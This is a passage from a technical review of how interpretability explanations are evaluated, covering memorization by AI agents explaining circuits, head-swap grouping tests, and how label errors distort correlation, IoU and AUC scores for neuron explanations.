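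Entity tracking has a similar problem on a larger scale. The original study described 40 heads as "value fetchers", which find the object in the right box and copy it to the end of the sentence. Haklay and colleagues tested all 40 on 500 examples, measuring how often each head attended most to the correct object, how often its output favored a wrong object, and how often replacing its output made the correct answer more likely. Some heads did not behave as the description implies. The researchers highlighted the ten worst heads on each test, but because this is only a ranking, it doesn't show that ten of the published roles are wrong.

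### Answers the model already knew

An agent can also match a published answer because its language model was trained on the paper. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. Without running experiments or searching the web, it listed the types of attention head, their functions and many of the exact layer and head numbers. It named all three published "name mover" heads, which copy the right name to the end, and all four heads that suppress the wrong name. It also added to another group two heads that the original study does not place there.

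GPT-5, the judge, recalled the circuit less accurately. It listed 7.6 as one of the heads that suppress the wrong name, but the published heads are 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10.

Memorization is easy to miss. Claude never mentioned during the analysis that it recognized the task, and most of its explanations did not use the original paper's terms. It also did not reproduce the published answers perfectly, although it had memorized them. For entity tracking, it said that it did not recognize the circuit, but still guessed a procedure much like the published one. Because so few circuits are well studied, an informed guess can come close to the published answer.

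To see how much the agent relied on its experiments, the researchers mixed the results with randomly shuffled ones. If the agent had worked purely from memory, its accuracy would not have changed. Accuracy on the indirect-object task fell substantially once shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mix, so the agent did use the evidence. Below that level, accuracy barely changed. The agent may have recognized the pattern despite the shuffled results, or it may have filled in missing information from memory, and the test cannot show which.

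Memorization makes errors in the literature harder to find. If the explaining model and the judge both learned the same mistaken role for a component from a paper, their answers will match and the mistake will count as a success. The case of head 2.6 came to light because the agent's answer differed from the published one. Newer models were probably trained on more of this literature, so such differences may become rarer even where the literature is wrong.

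### Testing groups by swapping components

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly affect the model's predictions. An attention head has one set of weights that determines which tokens it attends to (KQ) and another that determines what it copies from them (OV). The researchers swapped each set separately between two heads and measured the change in the model's predicted probabilities for the next token:

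distance = ½ × (√JSD(KQ swap) + √JSD(OV swap))

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is zero when two probability distributions are identical. The researchers averaged over 40 examples and computed the JSD for every pair of heads in a circuit.

A good grouping should put heads that are close to each other in the same group. The silhouette score measures this by comparing each head's average distance to its own group with its average distance to the nearest other group. It runs from −1 to 1, and a score near zero means the heads are about as close to another group as to their own.

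| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent's groups, average | Agent's groups, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Indirect objects, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Colored objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The published groups scored higher than random ones on every task, which is good evidence that they capture something real. Their scores are still low, and almost zero for colored objects. On most tasks, the agent's groups scored lower on average than the published ones, but its best run scored higher than the published groups on three of the five tasks. The greater-than task is absent, probably because its eight heads all share one published role and the test doesn't cover its other components.

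On four tasks, groupings with higher silhouette scores tended to agree more with the published groups, with rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.74. On the Pythia task, the correlation was only 0.03. This could be because the published roles are unreliable or because the test has a weakness.

A researcher could use the score to choose among several runs of an agent, since results vary a lot between runs. But the score evaluates only how the agent groups heads, so it would be a poor substitute for checking the explanations. An agent that correctly grouped the name movers but described them as heads that copy dates would get the same score as one that described them correctly. Swapping heads may also disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to their function, for instance because heads in different layers receive different inputs.

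The test is least useful for roles that belong to a single head, since that head has no partner to swap with. Four of the seven published roles in Pythia-160M are single-head roles, including the "previous-token" role of head 2.6.

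## What label errors do to an explanation's score

Wrong labels change an explanation's score even when the explanation, the unit and the test images stay the same. If the errors are independent of the unit's activation, a short formula gives the size of the change. For rare concepts, a few percent of false labels can make a good explanation look nearly worthless.

### The formula for independent errors

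Three numbers are enough for the calculation. The sensitivity s is the share of images with the concept that the labeler marks. The false-label rate f is the share of images without the concept that the labeler marks anyway, or 1 minus the specificity. The prevalence p is the share of images that truly show the concept. Labeled images are either correctly or falsely labeled, so their share of the dataset is

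p′ = sp + f(1 − p)

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) applies the same formula to a language model that looks for policy-violating content. If the error rates differ from item to item, s and f are averages. If the labeler flips each answer with the same probability ε, the formula becomes p′ = ε + p(1 − 2ε), as in *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026).

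The correlation score is the covariance of two lists divided by the product of their standard deviations, and label errors affect each part differently:

- An image with the concept gets the label with probability s, and an image without it with probability f, whatever the unit does. The covariance between activation and label is therefore (s − f) times the covariance between activation and true presence.
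- The activations do not change, so their standard deviation stays the same.
- The standard deviation of a yes-or-no list is √(p(1 − p)) for the true answers and √(p′(1 − p′)) for the labels.

Putting these together gives

observed correlation = true correlation × (s − f) × √(p(1 − p) / (p′(1 − p′)))

This also works for activations that vary in strength. The factor multiplying the true correlation is the correlation between the labels and the truth, so it cannot exceed 1. Independent errors can therefore only weaken a correlation, apart from chance variation in small samples. The factor is also the score that a perfect yes-or-no detector of the concept would get with those labels.

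Epidemiologists have the same problem when they misrecord who was exposed to a risk. According to the European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies*, errors that are equally common in sick and healthy people tend to shrink the measured effect. *Bias magnification in ecologic studies* describes one exception. When a study compares group averages, the errors push the groups' recorded exposure levels closer together without changing their disease rates, so the effect looks larger.

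IoU has a formula too, but the result also depends on how often the unit fires. Let a be the share of images that activate the unit, and o the share that activate it and show the concept. The observed overlap o′ contains the correctly labeled part of o and the falsely labeled part of the other active images:

o′ = so + f(a − o)

observed IoU = o′ / (a + p′ − o′)

Unlike the correlation, IoU can rise because of independent errors. Suppose a unit fires on half of 10,000 images for reasons unrelated to crosswalks, which appear in 1% of them. Its correlation with "crosswalk" is zero with or without errors. Flipping 13% of the labels at random raises its IoU from 0.01 to 0.12, because 1,374 images now have the label and half of those activate the unit. Oikarinen and colleagues show that adding labels at random raises IoU when the number of active unlabeled inputs, divided by the number that are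 neither active nor labeled, is greater than the current IoU. Good explanations of rarely active units are far from meeting this condition.

### The crosswalk neuron with noisy labels

The crosswalk neuron fires on 80 of the 100 crosswalk images and on 20 of the other 9,900. With correct labels, it has a correlation of 0.80 and an IoU of 0.67. Suppose instead that crowd workers mislabel 13% of the images, the error rate in the crowd study by Oikarinen and colleagues.

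The workers mark 87 of the 100 crosswalks. They also mark 13% of the other 9,900 images, which adds 1,287 false labels. So 94% of the 1,374 labeled images have no crosswalk. The correlation falls to 0.17 and the IoU to 0.05.

The result is much milder if annotators miss half of the crosswalks and add no false labels.

| Score | Correct labels | 13% of labels flipped | Half of true labels omitted |
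|---|---|---|---|
| P(concept \| active) | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| P(active \| concept) | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| IoU | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| Correlation | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.56 |

Missing half of the crosswalks produces only 50 wrong labels, while a 13% error rate produces 1,300. This is because a concept can be missed only in images that show it, but any other image can be falsely labeled as showing it.

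Finding every crosswalk would therefore help little while the false labels remain. If the workers marked all 100 crosswalks but still falsely labeled 13% of the other images, the correlation would rise only from 0.17 to 0.20. If they still missed 13 crosswalks but cut the false-label rate to 1%, the correlation would rise to 0.51.

Agreement between the workers would do little to reveal label errors, because two workers who each make independent mistakes on 13% of images still agree on 77% of them.

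A correlation of 0.17 is probably too pessimistic for real crowd workers, since few people would see a crosswalk in a photograph of a lizard. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), the later version of the crowd study, acknowledges that some images and concepts are harder than others. The 13% estimate also treats ImageNet's labels as correct, so some of the workers' apparent errors may be ImageNet's. The estimate comes from 300 images with nine workers each. The researchers chose concepts they considered clear, such as "lizard", so workers may do worse on vaguer descriptions.

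### Rare concepts

How much a given error rate lowers the correlation depends mainly on how common the concept is. The table shows the factor by which independent errors multiply the correlation.

| Prevalence | 13% of labels flipped | Half of true labels omitted |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| 10% | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| 1% | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| 0.1% | 0.07 | 0.71 |

As the concept gets rarer, the factor rises toward √s if the only errors are missing labels, but falls toward zero if some labels are false. When half of the positive labels are missing, √s is 0.71. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* points out that at a prevalence of 0.1%, a false-label rate of 0.1% makes about half of the positive labels false.

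An ImageNet class has about that prevalence, since each of the 1,000 classes labels 0.1% of the images. But the 12% of ImageNet labels that are wrong lower the correlation far less than the crowd workers' 13% do, because each image has a single label and a wrong one adds a false label to only one class. If the errors are spread evenly, a class with 50 labeled images has about 44 correct labels and 6 false ones, and the correlation falls to 88% of its value (ignoring images that show several classes). Crowd workers who answer a separate yes-or-no question about every image can add a false label each time, and with a 13% error rate the correlation falls to 7% of its value. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows whether it refers to images or to yes-or-no answers.

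The dependence on prevalence also makes scores from different datasets hard to compare. For two yes-or-no lists, the correlation score equals the Matthews correlation coefficient, a common measure for classifiers. *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient* (2024) lists this dependence as a drawback even when the labels are right. With label errors, the same neuron and explanation could get a much lower score on a dataset with fewer crosswalks.

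### Errors that raise a score

A few activation-dependent errors can make an explanation look better than it is. Suppose annotators overlook the 20 worn crosswalks on which the neuron is inactive. The remaining 80 crosswalk labels are all on images that activate the neuron, so the correlation rises from 0.80 to 0.89 and the IoU from 0.67 to 0.80. If the annotators also mistake the 20 pictures of blinds and staircases that activate the neuron for crosswalks, the labels match the activations exactly and both scores become 1, with only 40 of the 10,000 labels wrong.

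Such errors can also create a correlation where there was almost none. For example, a unit might fire on 100 images of fences, none of which shows a crosswalk. If the labeler correctly marks all 100 crosswalks but also marks 30 of the fences as crosswalks, the unit's correlation with "crosswalk" rises from −0.01 to 0.25. That is higher than the mostly correct explanation's correlation when 13% of its labels were flipped.

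Recall bias in epidemiology is a close parallel. People with a disease may be more likely than healthy people to remember an earlier exposure, which makes the link between exposure and disease look stronger. *Scientific Opinion of the PPR Panel on the follow‐up of the findings*, a review of research on pesticides and health, describes this bias as particularly harmful. A vision-language model that confuses fences with crosswalks, as the unit does, would have a similar effect.

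The crowd study, *Beyond Top Activations*, may contain a real case of label errors lowering scores. It scored explanations from several methods for 100 neurons of an image model and combined the same workers' votes in different ways. Explanations from the best method had an average correlation of 0.12 when the labels came from a majority vote, and 0.25 when the researchers combined the votes with predictions from SigLIP, a vision-language model.

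Some of this increase probably comes from correcting the workers' mistakes, since adding SigLIP's predictions also brought the estimates closer to the reference values in a validation test. But that method had also used SigLIP to choose its explanations. If SigLIP wrongly detects a concept in images that activate a neuron, the same error may lead the method to choose that concept and then raise the explanation's score. We can't tell from the scores alone how much of the increase is genuine.

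### The missing-labels and extra-labels tests

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues deliberately damage correct labels to find out which scores notice. They compare 18 metrics, most of them taken from 19 earlier studies, using two tests:

- The missing-labels test deletes each positive label with a probability of one half.
- The extra-labels test adds labels to randomly chosen inputs until about twice as many inputs have the label.

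The damaged labels simulate a wrong explanation. For the neuron that detects pets, keeping only half of the labels is like using the explanation "dog", which is too narrow, and doubling the number of labels is like using "animal", which is too broad. A useful metric should give both a lower score than "pet".

The researchers counted how many units' scores fell by more than 0.001, after rescaling each metric to run from 0 to 1. They used real units in eight settings:

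- output neurons of an ImageNet classifier and hidden neurons of another
- output neurons and hidden neurons of a network trained on Places365, a collection of scenes
- two sets of units trained to detect CUB's bird attributes
- output neurons for the 500 most common tokens in a small and a large version of GPT-2

They also simulated ideal units that fire exactly when the concept is present, using five prevalences from 0.01% to about 50%. To pass, a metric's score had to fall for more than 90% of units on average in both tests, with both real and simulated units.

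AUC is the probability that a random positive input ranks above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. It has two versions because either list can supply the ranking. Cosine similarity is like correlation but does not subtract each list's average first. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the cutoff changes.

| Metric | Missing labels, real | Missing labels, ideal | Extra labels, real | Extra labels, ideal | Passes |
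|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(concept \| active) | 98.7% | 100% | 0% | 0% | No |
| P(active \| concept) | 45.7% | 0% | 99.8% | 100% | No |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 60.0% | 70.4% | 69.7% | No |
| AUC, inputs ranked by label | 95.0% | 100% | 59.2% | 60.0% | No |
| AUC, inputs ranked by activation | 52.8% | 60.0% | 99.99% | 100% | No |
| F1 | 93.7% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | Yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | Yes |
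| Correlation | 99.4% | 100% | 99.9% | 100% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 100% | 99.3% | 100% | Yes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | Yes |
| Correlation, top and random inputs only | 87.8% | 100% | 60.3% | 43.6% | No |

Of the seven metrics not in the table, five failed and two gave inconclusive results.

P(concept | active) scores 0% on the extra-labels test because an added label can only raise it. P(active | concept) is weak at detecting missing labels because deleting labels at random doesn't change its average, so for real units it falls about half the time by chance.

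Most of the other failures involve rare concepts. For an ideal unit, doubling the number of positive labels lowers accuracy by the concept's prevalence, which is 0.1 for a concept in 10% of inputs but 0.0001 for one in 0.01%. IoU falls by 0.5 in both cases. When the researchers deleted half the positive labels of a concept with 1% prevalence, the correlation of a simulated ideal unit fell by 0.29, which matches the formula for independent errors. More metrics did well on CUB, where the researchers kept only attributes present in at least 5% of images.

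The tests are fairly robust to the researchers' choices. The conclusions stayed the same when they made smaller or larger changes to the labels, and when they made the tolerance ten times stricter or looser. In another check on ImageNet, they replaced the random sets of labels with real subclasses and superclasses, such as "dog" and "animal". AUC with inputs ranked by label then detected overly broad explanations for 52% of units instead of 17%, which is still far below 90%.

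IoU and F1 did poorly in one setting, which the averages don't show. When labels were missing, both fell for only 57% of the output neurons trained on Places365, while correlation fell for 99%. Correlation was the most consistent of the five metrics that passed, falling for at least 97% of neurons in every setting. In the two settings with hidden neurons, the correct concept was unknown, so the researchers used the one with the highest IoU, which may have made those settings too easy for IoU.

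A metric can pass both tests and still be unreliable, as cosine similarity does. The researchers added 1 to every activation of the CUB concept neurons, which does not change what the neurons detect. Cosine similarity's result dropped from 0.90 to 0.04, on a scale where 1 means that every correct explanation outscores every wrong one. The other metrics' results did not change.

### Scoring mostly the strongest activations

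Correlation passes both tests on the full dataset but fails the extra-labels test when half the inputs come from the unit's strongest activations and half are random. OpenAI's explain-and-simulate scoring uses this kind of sample.

To illustrate the problem, Huang and colleagues describe a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the explanation "the years 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the five random excerpts in OpenAI's test will include it about 0.5% of the time, and the explanation will get a perfect score in the other 99.5% of tests. Among the 300 highly rated explanations they checked, the simulation score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, which averaged 0.56. A weak correlation isn't surprising, though, because all the simulation scores were between 0.8 and 1.

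The same sampling protects the score from label noise. Suppose a researcher scores the crosswalk neuron on a sample of images. Half of the images activate the neuron, and 80% of those show a crosswalk. The other half are random.

| Images in the test | Correlation, correct labels | 13% of labels flipped | 100 labels added at random in the full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
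| Half active, half random | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Crosswalks make up about 40% of the second sample, so false labels no longer outnumber true ones. That makes the score much steadier, and crowd workers have far fewer images to judge. But an explanation that covers twice as many images as it should scores only 0.01 lower, because almost none of the extra images are in the sample.

EleutherAI, a research group, also uses weaker activations in its detection test. It draws activating examples from each tenth of the activation range and adds 20 random examples that do not activate the feature. Including weaker activations helps reveal explanations that fit only the strongest ones. The test does little to reveal explanations that are too broad, because 20 random examples will rarely include a rare concept.

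Researchers can still oversample strong activations if they correct for it afterward, as Oikarinen and colleagues do in their crowd study. They weight each image by its share of the full dataset divided by its chance of selection. The weighted score again estimates the correlation over all images, at about a thirtieth of the labeling cost. But the correction brings back the sensitivity to false labels. Images that were unlikely to be selected get large weights, so one false label on such an image can affect the score as much as many labels on strongly activating images.

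### Resisting noise or detecting wrong explanations

The missing-labels test deletes half of the labels to imitate a narrow explanation, but a careless annotator who misses half of the crosswalks produces the same list. If a metric's score falls in one case, it must also fall in the other. Any metric that passes the tests is therefore sensitive to label errors, and metrics that resist those errors can't detect the corresponding mistakes in an explanation.

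The version of AUC that ranks inputs by activation shows this clearly. With independent errors, it follows the formula

observed AUC = ½ + (π − π′) × (true AUC − ½)

Here π is the share of labeled inputs that truly show the concept, and π′ is the share of unlabeled inputs that do. If annotators miss half of the crosswalks, π is 1 and π′ is only 0.005, so the crosswalk neuron's AUC barely changes, from 0.899 to 0.897. This stability helps when labels are incomplete, but it also means that "crosswalk" and an explanation that covers only half of the crosswalks would have nearly the same AUC. AUC is much less robust to false labels. Flipping 13% of the labels reduces π to 0.06 and the AUC to 0.52, close to guessing.

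This kind of resistance is an advantage when people train classifiers. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) credits earlier work by Menon and colleagues with showing that maximizing AUC on corrupted labels leads to the same best classifier as correct labels would. But while classifiers are tested against fixed labels, researchers score an explanation by using labels to represent it and comparing them with a fixed unit. A metric that is insensitive to changes in the labels is therefore also insensitive to differences between explanations.

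Oikarinen and colleagues prefer the sensitive metrics because they think most real explanation failures are either too broad or too narrow. If a neuron responds to several unrelated things and the explanation names only one, the explanation is too narrow. If a neuron fires only on flying birds, the explanation "bird" is too broad. An explanation is also too broad if it names something that all the strongest activations share but that often appears without activating the neuron. The researchers advise against relying on a metric by itself if it fails either test.

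They make a partial exception for generated images. Labels taken from prompts have so many omissions that they consider it desirable for the usual metrics to be insensitive to missing labels. However, this insensitivity favors explanations that are too narrow. One remedy is to estimate P(active | concept) from generated images and P(concept | active) from people's judgments of the activating inputs, then combine the two into an F1 score.

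A sensitive metric depends on accurate labels. In a separate experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues measured how reliably metrics scored correct explanations above wrong ones for about 1,400 output neurons, where 1 is a perfect result. Correlation reached 0.94 with the dataset's labels but 0.70 with noisier labels from SigLIP. AUC with inputs ranked by activation fell from 0.81 to 0.54. AUC with inputs ranked by label stayed almost level, at 0.71 and 0.69, but was no better than correlation even on the SigLIP labels.

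For rare concepts, the main requirement is a false-label rate well below the prevalence. At a prevalence of 1%, a false-label rate of 1% lowers the score as much as if the explanation covered twice as many images as it should. To keep 90% of the true correlation, a labeler who misses nothing can falsely label at most about 0.23% of the images without a crosswalk. For a concept as rare as an ImageNet class, the limit is about one image in 4,300. Omissions do much less harm. A labeler who adds no false labels can miss 19% of the images with a rare concept and still keep 90% of the correlation.

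## What label errors do to the choice of explanation

A search can still pick an explanation that has lost most of its score to label errors, because the search only compares candidates with each other. If errors multiply every candidate's correlation by 0.7, the order stays the same. The order can change when errors reduce the right explanation's correlation by a larger proportion than those of other candidates.

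### A rival with better labels

Suppose the candidates for the crosswalk neuron include "traffic light". Traffic lights appear in 130 of the 10,000 images, and the neuron fires on 78 of those because traffic lights often stand next to crosswalks. With correct labels, "crosswalk" scores clearly higher than "traffic light", with an IoU of 0.67 against 0.51 and a correlation of 0.80 against 0.68.

Now suppose the annotators labeled every traffic light but missed a share m of the crosswalks, regardless of whether the neuron fires. The IoU of "crosswalk" becomes

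80(1 − m) / (100 + 20(1 − m))

This is 0.516 when m is 26% and 0.510 when m is 27%, while the score for "traffic light" stays at 0.513. So the search returns the wrong explanation once about 27% of the crosswalk labels are missing. If the search uses correlation instead, this happens just above 27%.

Some scores are much more sensitive to missing labels. Under P(concept | active), the two candidates start at 0.80 and 0.78, so losing 3% of the crosswalk labels reverses their order. P(active | concept) hardly changes when labels are missing and would keep "crosswalk" ahead. P(concept | active) is also a fairly poor guide in general. When Oikarinen and colleagues tested scores on neurons with known concepts, it averaged 0.67 out of 1, compared with 0.81 for IoU and 0.88 for correlation.

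The choice of explanation depends on the difference between the two omission rates and on which images contain the errors. If the annotators also missed 13% of the traffic lights, "crosswalk" would still have the higher IoU until they had missed 34% of the crosswalks. If every missed crosswalk were in an image that activates the neuron, 19 missing labels would be enough for "crosswalk" to lose its lead.

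A method can't choose a concept that is absent from its vocabulary. This may have limited the methods that use Broden's labels. In an automated comparison on a network trained to recognize ImageNet classes, Oikarinen and colleagues found that Network Dissection's explanations had an average correlation of 0.12, compared with 0.24 for the best method that names one concept. They think this is probably because Broden lacks the animal species that neurons in the late layers of such networks detect.

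### Why false labels favor common concepts

Label errors can change the ranking of candidates even when every concept has the same error rate, because false labels lower the scores of rare concepts more. A third candidate, "street", is present in 400 images. The neuron fires on only 90 of them, so "street" is far too broad, although those 90 are most of the images that activate the neuron. The table shows each candidate's correlation with the neuron.

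| Labels | "crosswalk" | "traffic light" | "street" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Half of each concept's labels missing | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| 30% of crosswalk labels missing, others correct | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| 1% of each concept's labels flipped | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| 13% of each concept's labels flipped | 0.171 | 0.165 | 0.175 |

In the last row, the worst explanation, "street", comes out slightly ahead. With correct labels, it scores badly because it applies to four times as many images as "crosswalk". Flipping 13% of the labels nearly removes that difference, leaving 1,596 images labeled "street" and 1,374 labeled "crosswalk". "Street" then leads because 90 of the activating images show a street and only 80 show a crosswalk.

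The leads in that row are also smaller than the chance variation in each score, about 0.01, so another set of random errors could give any of the three the highest score.

Common concepts therefore have an advantage when many labels are false, as do carefully annotated concepts when many labels are missing. A concept like "street" may well have both advantages. A common, easily labeled concept deserves some extra suspicion as an explanation, especially if a more specific candidate scored almost as well.

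### More candidates, more lucky winners

The more candidate explanations there are, the more likely it is that random label errors will make a wrong one rank above the right one. Suppose 20 wrong explanations each have a 5% chance of ranking above the right one because of these errors. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one does so is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰).

Yan and colleagues derived a guarantee that shows how the number of candidates matters. Let c* be the candidate that would score best with unlimited data and ĉ the one that scores best on the probing dataset. With probability at least 1 − δ,

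sim(f, ĉ) ≥ sim(f, c*) − 2r

where r is a margin that holds for all candidates at once. For IoU, their result gives

r = √(ln(2|C|/δ) / 2m)

Here |C| is the number of candidates and m is the number of inputs that are active or labeled. For "crosswalk", m is 120. At 95% confidence, the margin is 0.12 with one candidate and 0.21 with 1,000. The number of candidates is inside a logarithm, so making the list a thousand times as long less than doubles the margin. These are worst-case figures, and typical errors are smaller.

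The guarantee covers chance in which images are sampled for the probing dataset, but not wrong labels. Yan and colleagues define a concept by its labels, so a larger dataset labeled the same way would only make the search more likely to find the candidate that best fits those labels.

Their stability test has the same limit. It repeatedly resamples the probing images with replacement and reruns the search on each new dataset. A concept that wins in 95 of 100 runs is stable. But if annotators missed half of the crosswalks, about half of the crosswalks in every resampled dataset would be unlabeled too, and "traffic light" could win most of the runs. The test can still identify close contests, where a modest number of wrong labels could decide the winner.

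### Combinations such as "A or B"

Some methods also search over logical combinations of concepts, which suit units that respond to several unrelated things. But a combination can also fit label errors, because the second concept can cover images that should have the first label but don't.

Suppose 70 of the images that activate the crosswalk neuron show both a crosswalk and a traffic light. Ten more show only a crosswalk, and eight show only a traffic light. Among the images that don't activate the neuron, ten show both, ten show only a crosswalk and 42 show only a traffic light.

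| Explanation | IoU, correct labels | IoU, 30% of crosswalk labels missing |
|---|---|---|
| "crosswalk" | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| "traffic light" | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| "crosswalk or traffic light" | 0.54 | 0.53 |

With correct labels, adding "or traffic light" to the explanation "crosswalk" brings in only eight new images that activate the neuron and 42 that don't, so the score falls. When 30% of the crosswalk labels are missing, the same addition brings in 29 images that activate the neuron and 45 that don't. Most of those 29 show a crosswalk that the annotators didn't label. The search then returns "crosswalk or traffic light", and a reader would conclude that the neuron detects two things.

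As with labels added at random, adding a concept with "or" raises IoU when the ratio of activating to silent images that it newly covers is above the current IoU. Missing labels make this easier because they lower the current IoU and leave more activating images for the second concept to cover.

Combinations also lengthen the list of candidates. A vocabulary of 1,000 concepts has 499,500 pairs of the form "A or B", and including them raises the margin in the earlier example from 0.21 to 0.26. Many search methods penalize longer rules for this reason.

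One way to check a combination is to score it with labels from another source. In their automated comparison, Oikarinen and colleagues used the INVERT method to choose explanations with ImageNet's labels, then scored them with labels from SigLIP. Allowing combinations raised the average correlation from 0.19 to 0.23 on one network but lowered it from 0.13 to 0.11 on another. The drop could have occurred because INVERT fitted errors in ImageNet's labels, or because it maximizes AUC instead of correlation.

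### Choosing a unit for a concept

Researchers sometimes search in the other direction, starting with a concept and looking for the unit that matches it best. Independent label errors are much less of a problem here. All the candidates are compared with the same labels, so the errors multiply every unit's correlation by the same factor and change which unit matches best only by chance.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested a method that depends on this kind of search in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They trained probes, small classifiers that predict a yes-or-no label from a language model's activations. One probe used all the activations directly, and the other used only the 128 sparse-autoencoder features whose average values differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. They expected wrong labels to affect the second probe less, because a probe limited to a few meaningful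 features should be less able to fit the errors.

The selection step should tolerate random label errors fairly well. With equal numbers of "yes" and "no" examples, randomly flipping a share ε of the labels multiplies every feature's difference in averages by 1 − 2ε, so the features stay in the same order. When half the labels are flipped, all the differences vanish and the selection is random.

The experiment covered 113 datasets, with tasks such as recognizing spam and telling whether a headline came from the front page. The researchers flipped between 0% and 50% of the training labels, in 11 steps, and tested the probes on unaltered labels. On average, the sparse-autoencoder probe was no better than ordinary logistic regression at any noise level, though it did better on some individual datasets. Repeating the experiment with a second language model led to the same conclusion.

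One feature did expose wrong labels in CoLA, a well-known dataset of English sentences labeled as grammatical or not. The feature seemed to fire on ungrammatical text. When Kantamneni and colleagues looked at sentences where it fired although the label was "grammatical", they found that many were ungrammatical. They then asked three language models to judge 1,000 CoLA sentences, and the majority vote contradicted 25% of the labels. The true error rate may be lower, since native speakers disagreed with 13% of the labels in a similar, earlier check.

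On the sentences where the vote and the label disagreed, the single feature was more accurate than the 128-feature probe, which was more accurate than logistic regression. This comparison somewhat favors the feature, because the original label counts as wrong on all of these sentences, so a classifier that has learned to reproduce the labels will do badly. Across all sentences, the three were about equally accurate.

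Logistic regression could also find the mislabeled sentences. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a companion post, says that the features made such problems easier to notice but revealed nothing that ordinary probes couldn't.

Good labels can also expose wrong explanations. One feature separated places in Italy from other places almost perfectly (AUC 0.989), but its automatically written description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

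### Training a network on noisy concepts

In a concept bottleneck model, wrong concept labels affect the network itself, because it learns from them. The model first predicts named concepts, such as "grey back" or "orange beak", and then uses only those predictions to choose the final answer, such as a species of bird. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) trained these models on deliberately damaged labels in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*. When labels are used only to describe a finished network, wrong ones can spoil the description but leave the network unchanged.

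They flipped each concept label with a probability of 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, and corrupted the class labels at the same rates. Corrupting only the concept labels did almost as much harm as corrupting both. The table gives results for CUB, the collection of bird photographs.

| Labels flipped | Species correct | Concepts correct | Concept alignment | Species correct after fixing every concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
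| 0% | 74.3% | 96.5% | 84.3% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 50.4% | 91.6% | 71.8% | 95.7% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 85.4% | 58.4% | 53.1% |

Park and colleagues measure interpretability by concept alignment, which is how well the model's internal representations match the true concepts. The last column gives results for intervention, in which a person corrects the predicted concepts before the model names the species. With 40% of the labels flipped, correcting every concept still left the model below the 74.3% that the model trained without flipped labels reached with no intervention.

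Label errors reduced accuracy less on a second dataset, of 50 kinds of animals. Accuracy fell from 86.5% to 82.3% with 20% of the labels flipped, and to 41.9% with 40% flipped.

The harm was very uneven, although every concept had the same share of wrong labels. About 23% of the concepts lost more accuracy than average. With 40% of the labels flipped, the model was right about these concepts 39.6% of the time and about the others 98.6% of the time. For 189 of the 200 species, the harder-hit concepts included all five of the concepts that most influenced the prediction.

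Park and colleagues suggest that rare concepts are harder to learn from noisy labels. At the 40% noise level, most concepts had about 2,000 positive labels, whatever their true frequency. Similar counts also helped "street" overtake "crosswalk" in the earlier example.

Their remedy has two stages. During training, they use sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights that still work well after a small change:

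minimize over w the largest value of loss(w + e), for changes e no larger than ρ

When the model is in use, a person corrects the concepts whose predictions are most uncertain. With 20% of the labels flipped, the new training method alone raised accuracy on CUB from 50% to 54%. Combining it with corrections to the ten most uncertain concepts raised accuracy to 85%. Without the new training method, correcting the ten most uncertain concepts gave 82%, while correcting ten random ones gave 62%.

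Most of the benefit therefore came from choosing the right concepts to correct, and that benefit depends on a person who knows the right answers. The remedy barely helped the most heavily damaged model, which reached only 12% after ten corrections.

### Comparing methods instead of explanations

Noisy labels are less of an obstacle to finding the best explanation method, which is often what researchers want to do. Oikarinen and colleagues report that the ranking of five methods stayed stable when crowd workers' labels replaced SigLIP's, though one method rose from fourth place to second on one of the two networks. The gap between second and third place on that network was smaller than the margin of error.

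Averaging explains much of this stability. Suppose one method's explanations are truly better by 0.03 in correlation, and label errors add random variation with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the difference for each neuron. For a single neuron, the worse method would score higher 38% of the time. Averaging over 100 neurons shrinks the standard deviation to 0.01, so the worse method would score higher in only about one in 700 comparisons. The ranking of methods can therefore be reliable even when many explanations of individual neurons are wrong.

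Averaging over neurons removes only the errors that differ from neuron to neuron. If the labels are consistently worse for rare concepts, a method that gives specific explanations will lose points on most neurons, and testing more neurons will not correct its ranking.

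## Learning rules from examples with wrong labels

Concept induction learns its rule from positive examples, which are images that activate the neuron strongly, and negative examples, which activate it weakly or not at all. Background facts list what each image contains.

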